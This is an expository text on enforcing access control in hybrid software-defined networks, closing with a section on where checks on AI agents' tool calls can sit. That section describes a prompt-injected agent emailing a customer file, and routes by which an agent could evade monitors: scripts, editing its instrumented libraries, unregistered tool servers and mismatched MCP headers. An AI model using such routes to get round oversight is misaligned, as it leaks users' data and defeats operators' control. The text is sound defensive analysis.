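d(G₁, G₂) = |V₁| + |V₂| − 2|V₁ ∩ V₂| + |E₁| + |E₂| − 2|E₁ ∩ E₂|

V₁ and E₁ are the devices and links in the earlier graph, and V₂ and E₂ are those in the later one. Since every device has a unique label, the distance is the number of devices and links that appear in one graph but not in the other. It is 0 if nothing has changed and 1 after the administrator adds the link between R2 and R3. If another link fails in the same interval, the distance is 2.

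If the distance is above 0, the program starts a search. From each machine, it follows a packet from router to router, branching at every port through which the local rules let the packet leave. If a branch reaches a destination that the policy forbids, the program has found a violation and the interface that let the packet through. In the example, the branch through R1 and R2 enters R3 at the new interface and continues to data centre B. The program reports that interface and adds the missing rule.

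Amin and colleagues tested this in the network emulator Mininet, with up to five links failing or appearing at random and machines that deliberately sent packets to forbidden destinations. Auto-PDTC delivered a larger share of legitimate packets and let fewer forbidden ones through than an administrator who finds and fixes violations by hand. This is weak evidence for the size of the advantage, because the result depends on how slow the administrator is. Most of the tests used about five switches. The share of forbidden packets fell as the interval between checks grew, which is puzzling because a later check leaves a gap open for longer. The explanation Amin and colleagues give doesn't account for this.

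With the ten-second interval used in some tests, a new link can also carry forbidden traffic for up to ten seconds before Auto-PDTC detects it, plus the time needed to install the rule. Rojas and colleagues summarise a later system, PrePass-Flow, which uses machine learning to predict which links will fail, works out where the access rules will then need to be, and installs them early. Predicting failures would not have helped with the link between R2 and R3, which someone plugged in on purpose.

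### When the controller fails

A controlled switch can also revert to traditional forwarding when it loses its controller, if its failure mode allows it. To emulate old switches in their network, Amin and colleagues set the failure mode of Open vSwitch, a widely used software switch, to "standalone" and disconnected it from the controller. An operator who chooses this setting keeps the network running when the controller fails, but the controller's rules do not apply until the connection is restored.

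RetroFlow, by Guo and colleagues, deliberately uses this kind of fallback in wide-area networks. These networks are usually divided into domains, each with its own controller. If a controller fails, others can take over its switches, but each controller regularly collects statistics on every flow at each of its switches and can handle only so many. Taking over too many switches will overload a controller, which can make one controller after another fail. Some commercial switches can change between an SDN mode, in which they follow flow rules, and a legacy mode, in which they forward by destination using a table that OSPF maintains. RetroFlow therefore assigns only some of the switches that lost their controller to the surviving controllers and puts the rest in legacy mode.

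When a switch loses its controller, it asks the backup controllers to take over. They may refuse, and the refusal carries an instruction to change to legacy mode. To choose which switches to keep, RetroFlow counts a flow *l* as recovered if

Σᵢ βᵢˡ xᵢ ≥ 1

Here xᵢ is 1 if switch *i* stays in SDN mode and 0 otherwise. The term βᵢˡ is 1 if the flow crosses switch *i* and that switch has at least two routes to the flow's destination. A flow is recovered if a controller can still reroute it from at least one switch. Among the arrangements that recover enough flows without overloading any controller, the best has the lowest communication overhead, which is the sum of each retained switch's delay to its controller multiplied by its number of flows. Finding the exact optimum is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case quickly. RetroFlow uses a heuristic that repeatedly picks the switch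 with the most unrecovered flows and assigns it to the controller with the lowest delay that has room.

In a worked example from Guo and colleagues, five switches lose their controller. Taking over all five would require room for eleven flow records, but the nearest surviving controller has room for five. RetroFlow assigns two switches to that controller and puts the other three in legacy mode. All three flows in the example can still be rerouted.

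Guo and colleagues simulated an AT&T network with 25 switches and six controllers. When one controller failed, RetroFlow recovered every flow, with up to 52.6% less communication overhead than a method that assigned each switch to its nearest controller. When two failed, RetroFlow recovered between 71% and 99% of the flows, depending on which two. The nearest-controller method recovered all of them but overloaded controllers. When the target was lowered to 90% of flows, RetroFlow reduced the overhead by up to 61.2%.

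These figures measure whether controllers can still steer traffic, not whether the access rules still apply. Suppose the rule that bars visitors from the payroll server was on one of the three switches now in legacy mode. That switch forwards by destination alone, so it lets the visitors' packets through. If the packets also pass through one of the two switches that a surviving controller took over, the controller could install the rule there, but RetroFlow's calculation does not consider access rules. A new flow that crosses only the three legacy switches is not checked against any controller rule, as in the walk from A to B. Guo and colleagues did not measure how many forbidden packets would get through.

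Ethane's switches, by contrast, had no traditional forwarding to fall back on, so a controller failure interrupted traffic until a backup took over. In a test at Stanford, downloading 275 files took about 26 seconds with no failures and 43 seconds when the controller failed four times. That delay from failing closed seems modest for an office network. A long-distance carrier might prefer RetroFlow's tradeoff, in which case it should copy the most important access rules into the switches' traditional configuration before any failure, and then keep both copies up to date.

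## Forcing traffic through a controlled switch

The visitor's laptop reached the payroll server unchecked because both machines were connected to old switches. An operator who can't replace those switches can still force the packets through a switch that the controller manages, or find a way for the controller to manage the old switches too. *Panopticon* (Levin, Canini and colleagues, 2014) gives the most thorough design for the first approach.

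### Confining a port

The operator first chooses the ports that the controller should govern, called SDN-controlled ports. A port here is a socket on a switch, old or new, where a machine plugs in. Panopticon provides waypoint enforcement for each chosen port, meaning that every packet to or from the port crosses at least one controlled switch. Because this covers both directions, the operator needs to choose only one end of a connection. For example, choosing the payroll server's port sends every visitor's packet for the server through a controlled switch.

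As in the graph test, deleting the controlled switches and their links from the network map leaves connected groups of old switches. Each group is a cell block, within which machines can reach each other without passing through an enforcement point. The frontier of a cell block is the set of controlled switches directly linked to it. A port's solitary confinement tree consists of a spanning tree of its cell block (a set of links that connects all the block's switches without forming a loop) and the links from the block to its frontier.

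Each tree has one VLAN label. When the machine on the port sends a packet, the old switch adds the label, and the old switches forward the packet only along links that carry that label. No other machine is on the tree, so the packet can only go to the frontier. Almost all old switches can already separate VLANs this way. Canini, Feldmann and colleagues (2014), in *Software-Defined Networks*, add that software can compute the trees in advance and install them on the old switches through SNMP, a long-established protocol for managing network devices.

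A broadcast from a confined port also reaches only the frontier, so the controlled switches must answer hardware address requests on behalf of the other machines.

### Two packets through eight switches

Levin and colleagues illustrate the design with a network of eight switches and six controlled ports, A to F. Port A is on old switch 5, which shares a cell block with old switches 1 and 3. Controlled switches 2 and 4 border this block, so the tree for A has two branches, one from 5 through 1 to 2 and the other from 5 through 3 to 4. Port B is on old switch 6. The only controlled switch bordering its block is 2, so B's tree is the single link from 6 to 2.

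Suppose the machine on A sends a packet to the machine on B. Switch 2 is on both frontiers, so the controller uses it for this traffic. Switch 5 adds A's label and sends the packet through switch 1 to switch 2, which looks for a matching rule in its flow table. If the rule forbids the connection, switch 2 drops the packet. Otherwise it replaces A's label with B's and sends the packet to switch 6, which removes the label and delivers it. Switch 2 checks the reply in the same way.

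A packet from B to E needs an extra step because no controlled switch is on both frontiers. Switch 2 receives the packet from switch 6, checks it, and sends it through a tunnel to a controlled switch on E's frontier. A tunnel is a fixed path between two controlled switches, and it may run through old switches. The second controlled switch adds E's label and forwards the packet along E's tree. When traffic crosses two or more controlled switches, the controller also has finer choices, such as spreading the load over several paths.

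Panopticon hides this from the person who writes the policy by presenting the network as if it contained only the controlled switches, with each controlled port attached directly to its frontier. Canini and colleagues expect operators to move ports over one at a time, giving each port the same policy it had before. A port's rules are then all on controlled switches, so operators don't have to remember which old switch holds some of them.

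### Running out of labels

Giving each pair of ports its own VLAN through a controlled switch would be a more obvious scheme, but it would need too many VLANs. In the campus network that Levin and colleagues studied, they wanted the controller to govern 1,296 ports, which make 1,296 × 1,295 / 2 = 839,160 pairs. The VLAN field in a packet allows only 4,096 values, and many switches support fewer.

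Using one tree per port reduces the number of labels needed to 1,296. Panopticon reduces it further by reusing a label across trees that share no old switches. The old switches on one tree then never receive traffic from another tree with the same label, and a controlled switch that borders both trees can tell their packets apart by the port they arrive on.

The office from the previous section, with ten switches around a central one, shows how many labels this saves. Suppose each office switch has 48 ports and the operator upgrades only the central switch. Without the central switch, the network splits into ten cell blocks of one switch each. The 480 ports need 480 trees, but all ten blocks can use the same 48 labels, whereas one label per pair of ports would take 114,960. The trees also put traffic between machines on the same office switch under the controller, which upgrading the central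 switch alone did not.

The saving depends on having many separate blocks. If every tree spans its whole block, two ports in the same block can't share a label, so a block can't hold more controlled ports than there are labels. With 256 labels, 1,296 controlled ports need at least six blocks. An operator whose old switches support few labels has to upgrade more switches to split the network into smaller blocks.

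### A campus of 1,711 switches

Levin and colleagues simulated upgrades of the campus network, which had 1,711 switches, 412 of them candidates for replacement. They counted a plan as feasible if the old switches had enough labels for the trees and the controlled switches had enough memory for the rules. The table shows how many upgrades were needed before the controller could govern all 1,296 candidate ports.

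| VLAN labels that the old switches support | Upgraded switches needed | Share of the 412 candidates |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 33 | 8% |
| 512 | about 95 | 23% |
| 512, with a smaller frontier | 56 | 14% |
| 256 | more than 140 | more than 34% |

Halving the number of labels from 1,024 to 512 nearly triples the number of new switches. A smaller frontier offsets much of that increase, because a tree that ends at fewer controlled switches crosses fewer old ones, so more trees can share a label. But each port then has fewer routes, and fewer left if one fails.

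Levin and colleagues conclude that upgrading 10% of the distribution switches (those that connect the office switches to one another) is enough to run most of an enterprise network as a single SDN, which is encouraging for operators whose old equipment is reasonably capable. But the result comes from a simulation of one campus, and a network with a different shape, or with a few very large blocks, could need many more upgrades for the same coverage.

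The choice of which switches to upgrade also matters. *Joint Switch Upgrade and Controller Deployment in Hybrid Software-Defined Networks* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2019) chooses switches for long-distance networks by the number of flows each one carries. In its example, six switches carry 2, 3, 2, 5, 3 and 3 units of traffic. Of the 20 ways to upgrade three of them, the best put 11 units under the controller's control. Upgrading the two switches that carry 2 units and one that carries 3 would put only 7 under its control. The method also has to place the controllers so that none is overloaded and delays stay short, which makes the problem NP-hard.

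The method aims to maximize controllable traffic, which suits an operator who wants to balance load. But protecting a payroll server requires every flow to that server to cross a controlled switch, and an upgrade plan can make a large share of total traffic controllable while some flows to the server still bypass those switches.

### What the detour costs

Suppose the office with three switches in a row, where only C takes rules, adopts Panopticon. An accountant's computer is plugged into switch A and the payroll server into switch B. A packet from the computer to the server used to cross only the link from A to B. Now it goes from A through B to C, which checks it, and back to B, so it crosses three links. The link between B and C now carries every packet between the two machines once in each direction. All other traffic between controlled ports on A and B adds to the load on that link.

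The effect depends on the layout. In the office with a central switch, packets between different office switches already passed through the central switch, so their routes stay the same. Only routes between machines on the same office switch get longer, from no links between switches to two. An operator can also limit the extra load by leaving ports uncontrolled when their traffic is heavy and harmless, such as those of two backup servers that copy files to each other all night.

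Besides the simulations, Levin and colleagues sent traffic through emulated portions of a real enterprise network to study the effect on performance, and they ran a prototype on hardware switches. Confining traffic this way is the step most likely to fail in practice, and the prototype shows that ordinary old switches can do it.

### What stays outside the guarantee

Waypoint enforcement applies only to traffic with a controlled port at one or both ends. If packets between two uncontrolled ports pass through no controlled switch, the old switches forward them as they did before. The operator can still filter this traffic with access control lists on the old switches.

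The guarantee also depends on the old switches, which no longer make policy decisions but must still apply the labels correctly and keep the trees apart. The old switches and the account that configures them are therefore part of the security apparatus, by Anderson's argument about exemptions. An intruder who can change the VLAN settings on switch B can put the laptop and the payroll server on the same tree, and the packets between them will never reach C.

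Changes to the cabling cause a similar problem. Inside a tree, the old switches run the spanning tree protocol, which prevents loops and finds another route when a link fails. The guarantee still holds after a failure, because the replacement route carries the same label and still leads only to the frontier. A new link can break the guarantee. Suppose two cell blocks use the same labels, and somebody connects them with a cable on ports that accept every label. The cable joins two trees that had no switch in common, and the machines at their ends can exchange packets that never pass through a controlled switch.

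Canini and colleagues note that software has to recompute the trees when the physical topology changes. The software therefore has to detect the new cable, as Auto-PDTC did for access control lists by comparing successive maps of the network. Until the new trees are in place, the two machines have a bypass path. An operator can avoid this by configuring unused ports on old switches to carry no labels, so that a new cable carries no traffic until someone enables its port.

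### Controlling the old switches instead

Instead of detouring traffic, an operator can turn the old switch itself into an enforcement point. Hand and Keller (2014) tried this in *ClosedFlow* with Cisco switches that were more than ten years old, using only the switches' existing features. Their controller logs in to each switch remotely and writes ordinary configuration commands that act as flow rules.

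An OpenFlow rule that sends packets from one address to another through port 2 becomes an access list that matches the two addresses and a route map that sends matching packets to the neighbour on port 2. A rule that drops the packets needs only the access list. The switches run a small instance of OSPF so that the controller can reach them, and they report link changes to the controller through remote logging.

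When a packet matches no rule, an OpenFlow switch holds it and asks the controller what to do. Hand and Keller could not fully reproduce this on old switches. An old switch can send the controller a log entry with the packet's header, but it then drops the packet and relies on the sender to try again. It can also send the whole packet to the controller, which is slow if there are many. Both methods are acceptable for access control because no packet reaches its destination without a decision.

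Memory is a tighter limit. The fast memory on these switches could hold 4,432 entries of the kind ClosedFlow uses. Hand and Keller extrapolated a limit of about 50,000 rules for a realistic company rule set, whose rules the switch could merge. The switch began to fail at about 500 rules when the addresses were random, and at about 250 when the port numbers were random too. When the memory was full, the switch applied further rules in software, and the affected traffic slowed sharply until other rules were deleted.

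Route maps also leave a gap because they apply only to packets that a switch routes from one network to another. The switch can pass packets between two machines in the same VLAN without applying the route map, so an operator who wants ClosedFlow to check traffic between them has to put them in separate networks. *HARMLESS*, another design in the survey by Khorsandroo and colleagues, similarly gives each port on an old switch its own VLAN and sends all the traffic through a software switch that takes rules from a controller.

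*Telekinesis* (Jin, Lumezanu and colleagues, 2015) redirects traffic without reconfiguring the old switches, by using the way they learn addresses from arriving packets. The controller can tell an OpenFlow switch to send an old switch a special packet with the payroll server's hardware address as its source. The old switch then forwards packets for the server out of the port where the special packet arrived. In simulations on random networks in which 20% of the switches ran OpenFlow, the controller could change 70% of the paths.

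The next real packet from the server can overwrite an entry made this way by teaching the old switch the original port again. *Magneto* (Jin, Lumezanu and colleagues, 2017) gives the controller more control by using invented hardware addresses, called magnet addresses. The controller sends the machines unrequested address announcements, so that the accountant's computer associates the server's network address with a magnet address. The controller then uses special packets to teach the old switches where to send traffic for the magnet address. No machine has that address, so ordinary traffic should not overwrite the entry. In a laboratory network and in simulations of large enterprise networks, Magneto had full control over routing with 20% of the switches programmable.

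Full control over routing doesn't guarantee complete mediation. Magneto works only if the machines accept the announcements. A visitor who sets the server's real hardware address by hand can send packets that the old switches deliver directly. Attackers on local networks also commonly forge source addresses and send unrequested announcements, so an intruder could use the same method to steer traffic away from the controlled switch. Panopticon's trees don't depend on the sender's cooperation, because the old switch adds the label whatever the packet contains.

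ClosedFlow and Panopticon are the viable options for access control. ClosedFlow avoids the detour but uses up memory on old switches and scatters their rules across many devices, while Panopticon needs a few new switches and spare capacity on the links to them. An operator could use Panopticon's trees for most ports and access lists on the old switches for the few pairs whose traffic is too heavy for a detour.

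### Bypasses that open during an update

Packets may bypass a controlled switch during a change to the rules, even if every route crosses the switch before and after the change. The controller sends new rules to many switches, and the rules take effect at different times.

*Good Network Updates for Bad Packets* (Ludwig, Rost and colleagues, 2014) gives an example with four switches, in which both the old and new routes pass through a waypoint, s2, for instance a firewall. The old route runs from s1 to s2, s3 and s4, and the new route runs from s1 to s3, s2 and s4. If the controller sends all the rules at once and s1 applies its new rule first, s1 sends packets to s3, which still has its old rule and forwards them to s4. The packets then reach their destination without passing through the firewall.

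The controller can prevent this by updating the switches in rounds and waiting for them to confirm each round before starting the next. If s2 and s3 change in the first round and s1 in the second, no packet misses the firewall, but packets loop between s2 and s3 if s3 changes first. Updating s2, then s3, then s1 in three separate rounds avoids both problems.

A version of the graph test can check a proposed round. The graph contains the rules that are certain to be in force, plus both the old and the new rule of every switch that changes in the round, with the waypoint deleted. If a path from source to destination remains, the rule changes can arrive in an order that opens a bypass. In the one-round update, the path from s1 through s3 to s4 remains. If s2 and s3 change first, s1 still has only its old rule, which leads to the deleted s2, so no path remains. *Two Rounds Are Already Hard for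 Loop-Free Updates of Routing Trees* (Foerster, 2026) proves the corresponding test for loops, in which a round is safe exactly when the combined graph contains no loop.

The test checks only the rules, not packets already in transit. Suppose the firewall in the same network is at s3 instead of s2. The controller updates s1 and s3, receives their confirmations, and then updates s2. A packet that left s1 under the old rule may still be travelling to s2 and has not yet passed through the firewall. If it arrives after s2 has its new rule, s2 sends it straight to s4. Ludwig and colleagues prove that no order of updates is safe in such a case if packets can take arbitrarily long. The controller has to wait for the estimated maximum time a packet can spend in the network, and a longer wait gives a larger safety margin.

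Their algorithm, WayUp, keeps every packet on a route through the waypoint in four rounds, provided that the estimate holds:

1. It updates the switches that are only on the new route, which carry no traffic yet.
2. It updates switches that come after the waypoint on the old route but before it on the new one, if their new rules point backwards along the old route.
3. It updates the remaining switches before the waypoint on the new route, then waits until the old packets have left.
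4. It updates the switches after the waypoint.

WayUp does not prevent loops. In the four-switch example, it changes s3 before s2, so packets loop between them until s2 changes. These packets are delayed or lost, but they don't bypass the firewall.

For some changes, no update order prevents both loops and bypasses. Ludwig and colleagues describe one with five switches in which s1 must be updated after s4, s4 after s3, and s3 after s2, but updating s2 first would open a bypass. They also tested random changes with a program that searches for the fastest safe order, and it found one in roughly 85–90% of cases for networks of 14 to 31 switches. A simpler strategy, which updates as many switches as possible in each round, solved fewer cases because an early update can block all the later ones.

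Finding a good update order can also be slow. The main result of *Transiently Policy-Compliant Network Updates* (Ludwig, Dudycz and colleagues, 2017) is that deciding whether any order avoids both loops and bypasses is NP-hard. Foerster shows that even if the controller already has a three-round loop-free plan, deciding whether two rounds would suffice is NP-complete. This limit is tolerable for a policy layer because an extra round only makes the update slower. An operator who gives up on finding a safe order and updates everything at once takes a much bigger risk.

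### Stamping packets with a version

In *Abstractions for Network Update*, Reitblatt, Foster and colleagues (2012) avoid having to find an order for updating the switches by ensuring that each packet meets only old rules or only new ones, which they call per-packet consistency. Updating every switch at the same instant would not achieve this, because packets already crossing the network would start under the old rules and finish under the new ones.

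In this method, every packet receives a version number as it enters the network, and each rule applies only to packets with a particular number. The controller first installs the new rules on the interior switches, where they have no effect because no packet carries the new number. Then it tells the edge switches to stamp incoming packets with that number. It can delete the old rules once the last packet with the old number has left the network.

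Reitblatt and colleagues show the danger in a network with an entrance switch and three filter switches. At first, guests' packets go to filter 1, which blocks remote logins over the SSH protocol, while students' packets go to filter 2, which lets everything through. The operator wants to move the guests to filter 2 and have it block SSH. If the entrance switch changes first, guests' SSH logins pass through filter 2 until its new rule arrives. Waypoint enforcement alone would not catch this error, because the packets do cross a controlled switch. With version numbers, the entrance switch sends no guest packet to filter 2 until the new rule is ready.

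The method's main advantage is that it works for any change. Reitblatt and colleagues gave a computer-checked proof that any property of packets' paths that holds under both the old and the new rules also holds throughout the update. This covers waypoints and loops at the same time, even when no safe order exists. However, switches need enough memory to hold both sets of rules during the change, and the number takes up space in the packet header.

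Panopticon supports versioned updates because every packet to or from a controlled port passes through a controlled switch that can stamp it with a version number. Reitblatt and colleagues suggest putting this number in the VLAN field, but on the old switches that field already holds the tree's label, so the version needs its own place in the header. Versions protect only changes to flow rules, not changes to the trees, which reach the old switches one device at a time.

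*Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026), a survey of AI agents that operate networks, advises treating a change as a protocol with stages instead of a single tool call. According to the survey, reachability, isolation, waypoints and freedom from loops should hold in every intermediate state of the rollout, so checking only the final configuration isn't enough.

### A car with a check on every link

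A manufacturer that designs a whole network can put an enforcement point on every link, so traffic needs no detour to reach one. *Lightweight Zero Trust via Automotive SDN* (Wiemer and Wagner, 2026) proposes this for cars. In the newer designs it covers, a central vehicle computer connects to a few zone controllers, which are switches that each serve the cameras, door modules, brakes and other devices in one part of the car. Today the network trusts every factory-installed device throughout a service life of 15 years or more. Thieves have exploited this by reaching the wiring from outside and sending commands that seem to come from a trusted device.

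The first part of the proposal uses MACsec, a standard that encrypts and authenticates traffic on a single Ethernet link. The two ends of each link share a key, and each end drops any packet that wasn't authenticated with it. A rogue device plugged into the wiring has no key, so the zone controller drops whatever it sends. A compromised device can read only the links for which it holds keys, and VLANs and access lists on the zone controllers limit which other devices it can reach. Since every device connects through a zone controller, two neighbouring devices can't exchange packets unchecked the way the laptop and the server did.

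With only this first part, the factory sets the keys and rules once, and changing them means reprogramming the device or visiting a workshop. The second part adds an SDN controller on the vehicle computer and a small agent program on every zone controller and device. The controller makes the decisions, and the agents enforce them.

Wiemer and Wagner give an example in which the rear-right brake actuator starts sending unusual traffic. The zone controller detects the pattern and alerts the vehicle computer, which decides to isolate the actuator. The SDN controller then sends the zone controller changes that revoke the actuator's key, move its port to a quarantine VLAN and add an access list. This ends the encrypted session and stops the actuator's traffic from reaching the rest of the car, while the other links keep working.

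Keys reach the devices encrypted, and only a protected chip inside each device can decrypt them. Until a link has its key, the switch accepts only management messages and the messages that set up encryption. Each device also stores its last configuration, so the car starts even when the controller is unreachable. This is sensible for a car, but a device that should have lost access while the controller was unreachable keeps it until the controller returns.

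The design exists only on paper, and Wiemer and Wagner leave a demonstration on real automotive hardware to future work. They count five of NIST's seven zero trust principles as fully met. One of the five is least-privilege access granted for each session, but their own list of limitations calls it only partly met, because whoever holds a link's key can send on it until the key changes. They also assume that nobody compromises the vehicle computer, which makes every decision.

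The checks apply only at the network level, so a device with a valid key can still misbehave within the traffic that its rules allow. Cutting off a brake actuator is also more dangerous than cutting off a visitor's laptop. Wiemer and Wagner leave open how the car should keep braking safely after the controller has cut off an actuator, and when the controller should refuse to do so.

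## Where a check on an AI agent's actions can sit

An AI agent's tool call passes through several programs on its way from the model to an outside service, and any of them could check it. Whoever runs the agent must decide which ones will, much as a network operator decides which switches will check packets. Checks in some of these programs can use much more information about the action, but are also much easier to bypass, than checks in others.

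Suppose a sales employee asks an agent to summarise the quarter's sales and email the summary to a partner company. The agent queries the customer database, as the rules permit, and saves the result in a file called customers.csv. It then attaches the whole file, which includes every customer's name and address, to the email. The model may have made a mistake, or it may have followed instructions that an attacker hid in a document it read (an attack called prompt injection).

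The email passes four places where a check could stop it:

1. The model outputs a tool call with the function's name, send_email, the recipient's address and the name of the file. The agent's runtime reads the call.
2. The runtime's MCP client sends the call to a tool server that handles email.
3. The tool server runs the function, whose code asks the operating system to open the file and connect to the company's mail service.
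4. The mail service accepts the message and delivers it.

*Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* (Errico, 2026) specifies what a system that checks agents' actions must do and describes four architectures. The check can run in a gateway between the agent and its tool servers, in code inside the agent, in the operating system's kernel, or in a hook provided by the vendor that hosts the agent. For companies that control the tools but not the agent, Errico also recommends checks at the tools.

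In one of Errico's examples, an agent is allowed to read customer records and to email partners, but doing one after the other leaks the records. AARM therefore requires the checker to record what the agent has done in the session and what kinds of data it has read. If no label, pattern or rule classifies a piece of data, the checker treats it as the most sensitive kind. The checker needs no history to block actions that are always forbidden, such as deleting a production database. Its other decisions depend on the history. It blocks some actions only when the history makes them suspicious, as with the email, allows some normally forbidden actions when the user clearly asked for them, and suspends an action when it cannot determine whether to allow it.

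### Inside the agent's own program

A check in the agent's runtime can use the most information. Errico calls this SDK instrumentation, after the software development kits, or libraries, that developers use to build agents. A developer wraps the functions that run tools so that every call goes to the checker first. The checker can read the user's request, the conversation, the agent's memory and, in some frameworks, the model's reasoning. It could detect that the employee asked for a summary but the attachment holds raw records.

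Yuan, Su and Zhao (2026) built a check on tool calls, described in *AEGIS*, that works with 14 agent frameworks. A developer adds two lines of code, which patch the library that the agent uses to call its model. When the model's reply contains a tool call, the patched library pauses the agent and sends the call's name and arguments to a separate server. The server extracts the text in the arguments, down to 32 levels of nesting, and treats the call as suspicious if it can't extract everything. It compares the text with 22 patterns of known attacks, such as commands hidden in a database query. Then it applies the operator's own rules, which could limit who may receive email. The server allows the call, blocks it or holds it until a person decides.

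Aegis blocked all 48 attacks in a test suite that Yuan and colleagues built. It also wrongly stopped 6 of 500 harmless calls (1.2%), all of them database queries that contained an "or" condition. Over 1,000 calls, the median delay was 8.3 milliseconds, and 99% of calls were delayed by no more than 23.1 milliseconds. This hardly matters when a model usually takes one to thirty seconds to respond, although Yuan and colleagues measured the delay with the server running locally.

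The perfect score is weaker evidence than the measured delay. The suite consists of known techniques, mostly from the categories that the 22 patterns cover, and Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that Aegis may miss new variants. Only two of the 48 cases involved sending data out. The pattern for such cases looks for a payload together with an outside web address. An email call that gives only a recipient and a file name contains neither, so an operator would need a separate rule to stop an agent from emailing customers.csv.

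Yuan and colleagues also state that Aegis does not defend against tool or API calls from outside the instrumented client, despite their subtitle, *No Tool Call Left Unchecked*. Suppose the agent writes a script that logs in to the mail service and sends an email, then runs the script from the command line. Aegis can scan the script and the command that starts it, but the email itself does not pass through Aegis. Errico adds that instrumentation misses tools installed later.

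Errico's threat model treats the agent's framework as untrusted because it processes text that an attacker may have written. This architecture still puts the enforcement point inside that framework, and Errico rates its resistance to bypass as only medium. Aegis makes its decisions on a separate server, which protects the rules, but the code that requests each decision runs in the agent's process. An agent that can edit its installed libraries could remove that code.

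### At a gateway in front of the tool servers

A gateway puts the enforcement point outside the agent's process. The agent connects to the gateway instead of the tool servers, and the gateway forwards only the calls that the rules permit. Often the only change to the agent is the address it connects to. If the gateway stops working, tool calls fail, so the design fails closed.

The gateway receives each tool's published description and, for each call, the tool's name, arguments and results. For the email, it can read the recipient's address and the attachment's name. It doesn't receive the employee's request unless the agent passes it on. It can take into account that the agent read the customer table a minute earlier only if it can tell which calls belong together. Errico's gateway groups calls using a session identifier from each request. MCP dropped sessions and the header that identified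 them in July 2026, so an operator now has to supply an identifier some other way.

The same release also requires a request over HTTP to repeat the tool's name in a header, so that a gateway can route and authorise the call without opening the body (Model Context Protocol, 2026). A gateway that reads only the headers can decide whether the agent may use send_email, but not who may receive customers.csv, because the recipient and the file name are in the body.

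An attacker could also exploit the two copies of the name by sending a request that names a harmless tool in the header and send_email in the body. The gateway would approve the harmless tool, and the server would run send_email. Model Context Protocol therefore requires servers that process the body to reject requests in which the two names differ. The gateway's decision is reliable only if every server behind it follows this rule, which an operator can test by sending a mismatched request.

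A gateway does not cover ordinary web requests, raw database connections, local files or shell commands. It can also miss some MCP traffic. An agent's host can start a tool server as a program on the same machine and exchange messages with it through standard input and output (stdio). Those messages never cross the network, so a gateway on the network does not receive them.

MCP has no built-in step that decides whether a given agent may call a given tool with given arguments. Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit, an open-source layer between MCP clients and servers that was in public preview in April 2026, adds one. It checks every call against the operator's written rules, then allows it, denies it or requires approval. The toolkit also scans tool descriptions for hidden instructions, and for names that imitate those of other tools, before the model receives them. It inspects each server's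 response before the agent gets it, gives every agent a cryptographic identity, and keeps a tamper-evident log. In Microsoft's benchmarks, evaluating the rules took less than a millisecond per call.

Microsoft also tested the alternative of writing the safety rules into the model's instructions and relying on the model to follow them. In a test with 60 prompts, 45 of them adversarial, the policy violation rate was 26.67%. This is a good reason not to treat instructions as a security boundary, but it does not show how much the toolkit lowers the rate.

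The toolkit judges each call separately and does not yet evaluate sequences of calls, so it would let the agent read the customer table and then email the file if the rules permit each step. Microsoft also lists unregistered tool servers as a risk that the toolkit only partly covers. An agent that connects directly to such a server bypasses the toolkit.

### An approved call and the code behind it

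All the checks so far examine a request to run a function. Once the function starts, its code can do anything the operating system permits. If the gateway approves an email to a colleague, the mail server's code could send the message and also copy the attachment to a remote server. The tool's name, arguments and reported result would all look normal. AARM does not cover this. Errico writes that the checker can constrain which tools an agent calls and with what arguments, but cannot prevent bugs or malicious behaviour inside the tools.

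The extra behaviour need not be malicious. Adam, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Practically-Secure Tools for AI Agents*, give the example of a tool that writes text to a file but also reports the text's size to a metrics service, which its description doesn't mention. That might be fine for an open-source project but leak information about a secret one. They modelled the example on a recent data leak in OpenClaw, an AI agent program.

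Joos and Pradel (2026), in *AgentBouncer*, measured how much such tools matter for agents that write software. They combined 85 attack goals, such as stealing data or deleting system files, with ordinary programming tasks. They pursued each goal in four ways, for a total of 340 attacks: through instructions planted in the task, a malicious tool, a malicious script already on the machine, and code in the project that runs during tests. The table compares the agent on its own with five defences.

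| Defence | What it checks | Malicious-tool attacks that succeeded | All 340 attacks that succeeded | Tasks solved when nobody attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 100% | 99% | 71% |
| AgentSpec | Tool calls, against fixed rules | 89% | 29% | 64% |
| Drift | Tool calls, against a plan | 100% | 84% | 67% |
| LlamaGuard-Tool | Tool calls, with a classifier | 13% | 11% | 1% |
| AgentSentinel | System events, after they happen | 51% | 34% | 76% |
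| AgentBouncer | System calls, before they happen | 7% | 11% | 73% |

Checking tool calls did almost nothing against malicious tools unless the defence also made the agent useless. With AgentSpec, 89% of attacks still succeeded, and the rest failed only because it blocked so many harmless calls that the agent sometimes never reached the malicious one. LlamaGuard-Tool refused about 72% of harmless calls even when there was no attack. These results come from one agent, but the explanation applies to others too, because a call to a malicious tool can be identical to a call to a harmless one.

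### At the operating system

Whatever a tool is called, its code must make a system call, which is a request to the operating system's kernel, to open a file, start another program or use the network. The kernel can refuse the request. Errico's third architecture intercepts these requests with eBPF, which runs small programs inside the Linux kernel. It needs no change to the agent, and Errico rates it the most resistant to bypass of the four. To bypass it, an attacker would have to compromise the kernel or run the code on a machine that nobody monitors.

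A check at this level has little information to work with. For the email, the kernel receives a request to open customers.csv and another to connect to a numerical address. It has no record of the employee's request or the agent's reason for opening the file, and encryption usually hides what the program sends. Steinder and Franke (2026) add in *Towards an Agent Operating System* that no existing operating system distinguishes reversible actions from irreversible ones such as sending an email. Errico concludes that a kernel monitor alone cannot satisfy AARM, and recommends using one as a backstop to enforce fixed prohibitions.

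AgentBouncer, the system that Joos and Pradel built, supplies the missing context. The agent notifies it whenever a tool starts or finishes, and passes on the user's task, the tool call and the model's stated reason for the call. While the tool runs, a Linux feature holds each relevant system call until AgentBouncer decides. AgentBouncer first looks for an earlier decision on the same request, then for a match in a list of 60 routine permissions, such as running standard system programs. If it finds neither, it checks whether an earlier approval covers the whole folder. If not, it asks a language model, the arbiter, whether the request is safe and whether the task needs it. The arbiter denies anything unsafe. The less necessary a request seems, the higher the arbiter's confidence in its safety must be for approval.

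At the kernel level, installing software and stealing data can both appear as an encrypted connection to some address, so network traffic needs separate treatment. AgentBouncer blocks every outside connection except those to its own proxy, which decrypts web requests and shows the arbiter their full address and contents. For other kinds of connection, the arbiter receives only the destination's name and port. It would therefore see customers.csv if a mail tool sent the file through a web interface, but not if the tool used the traditional mail protocol.

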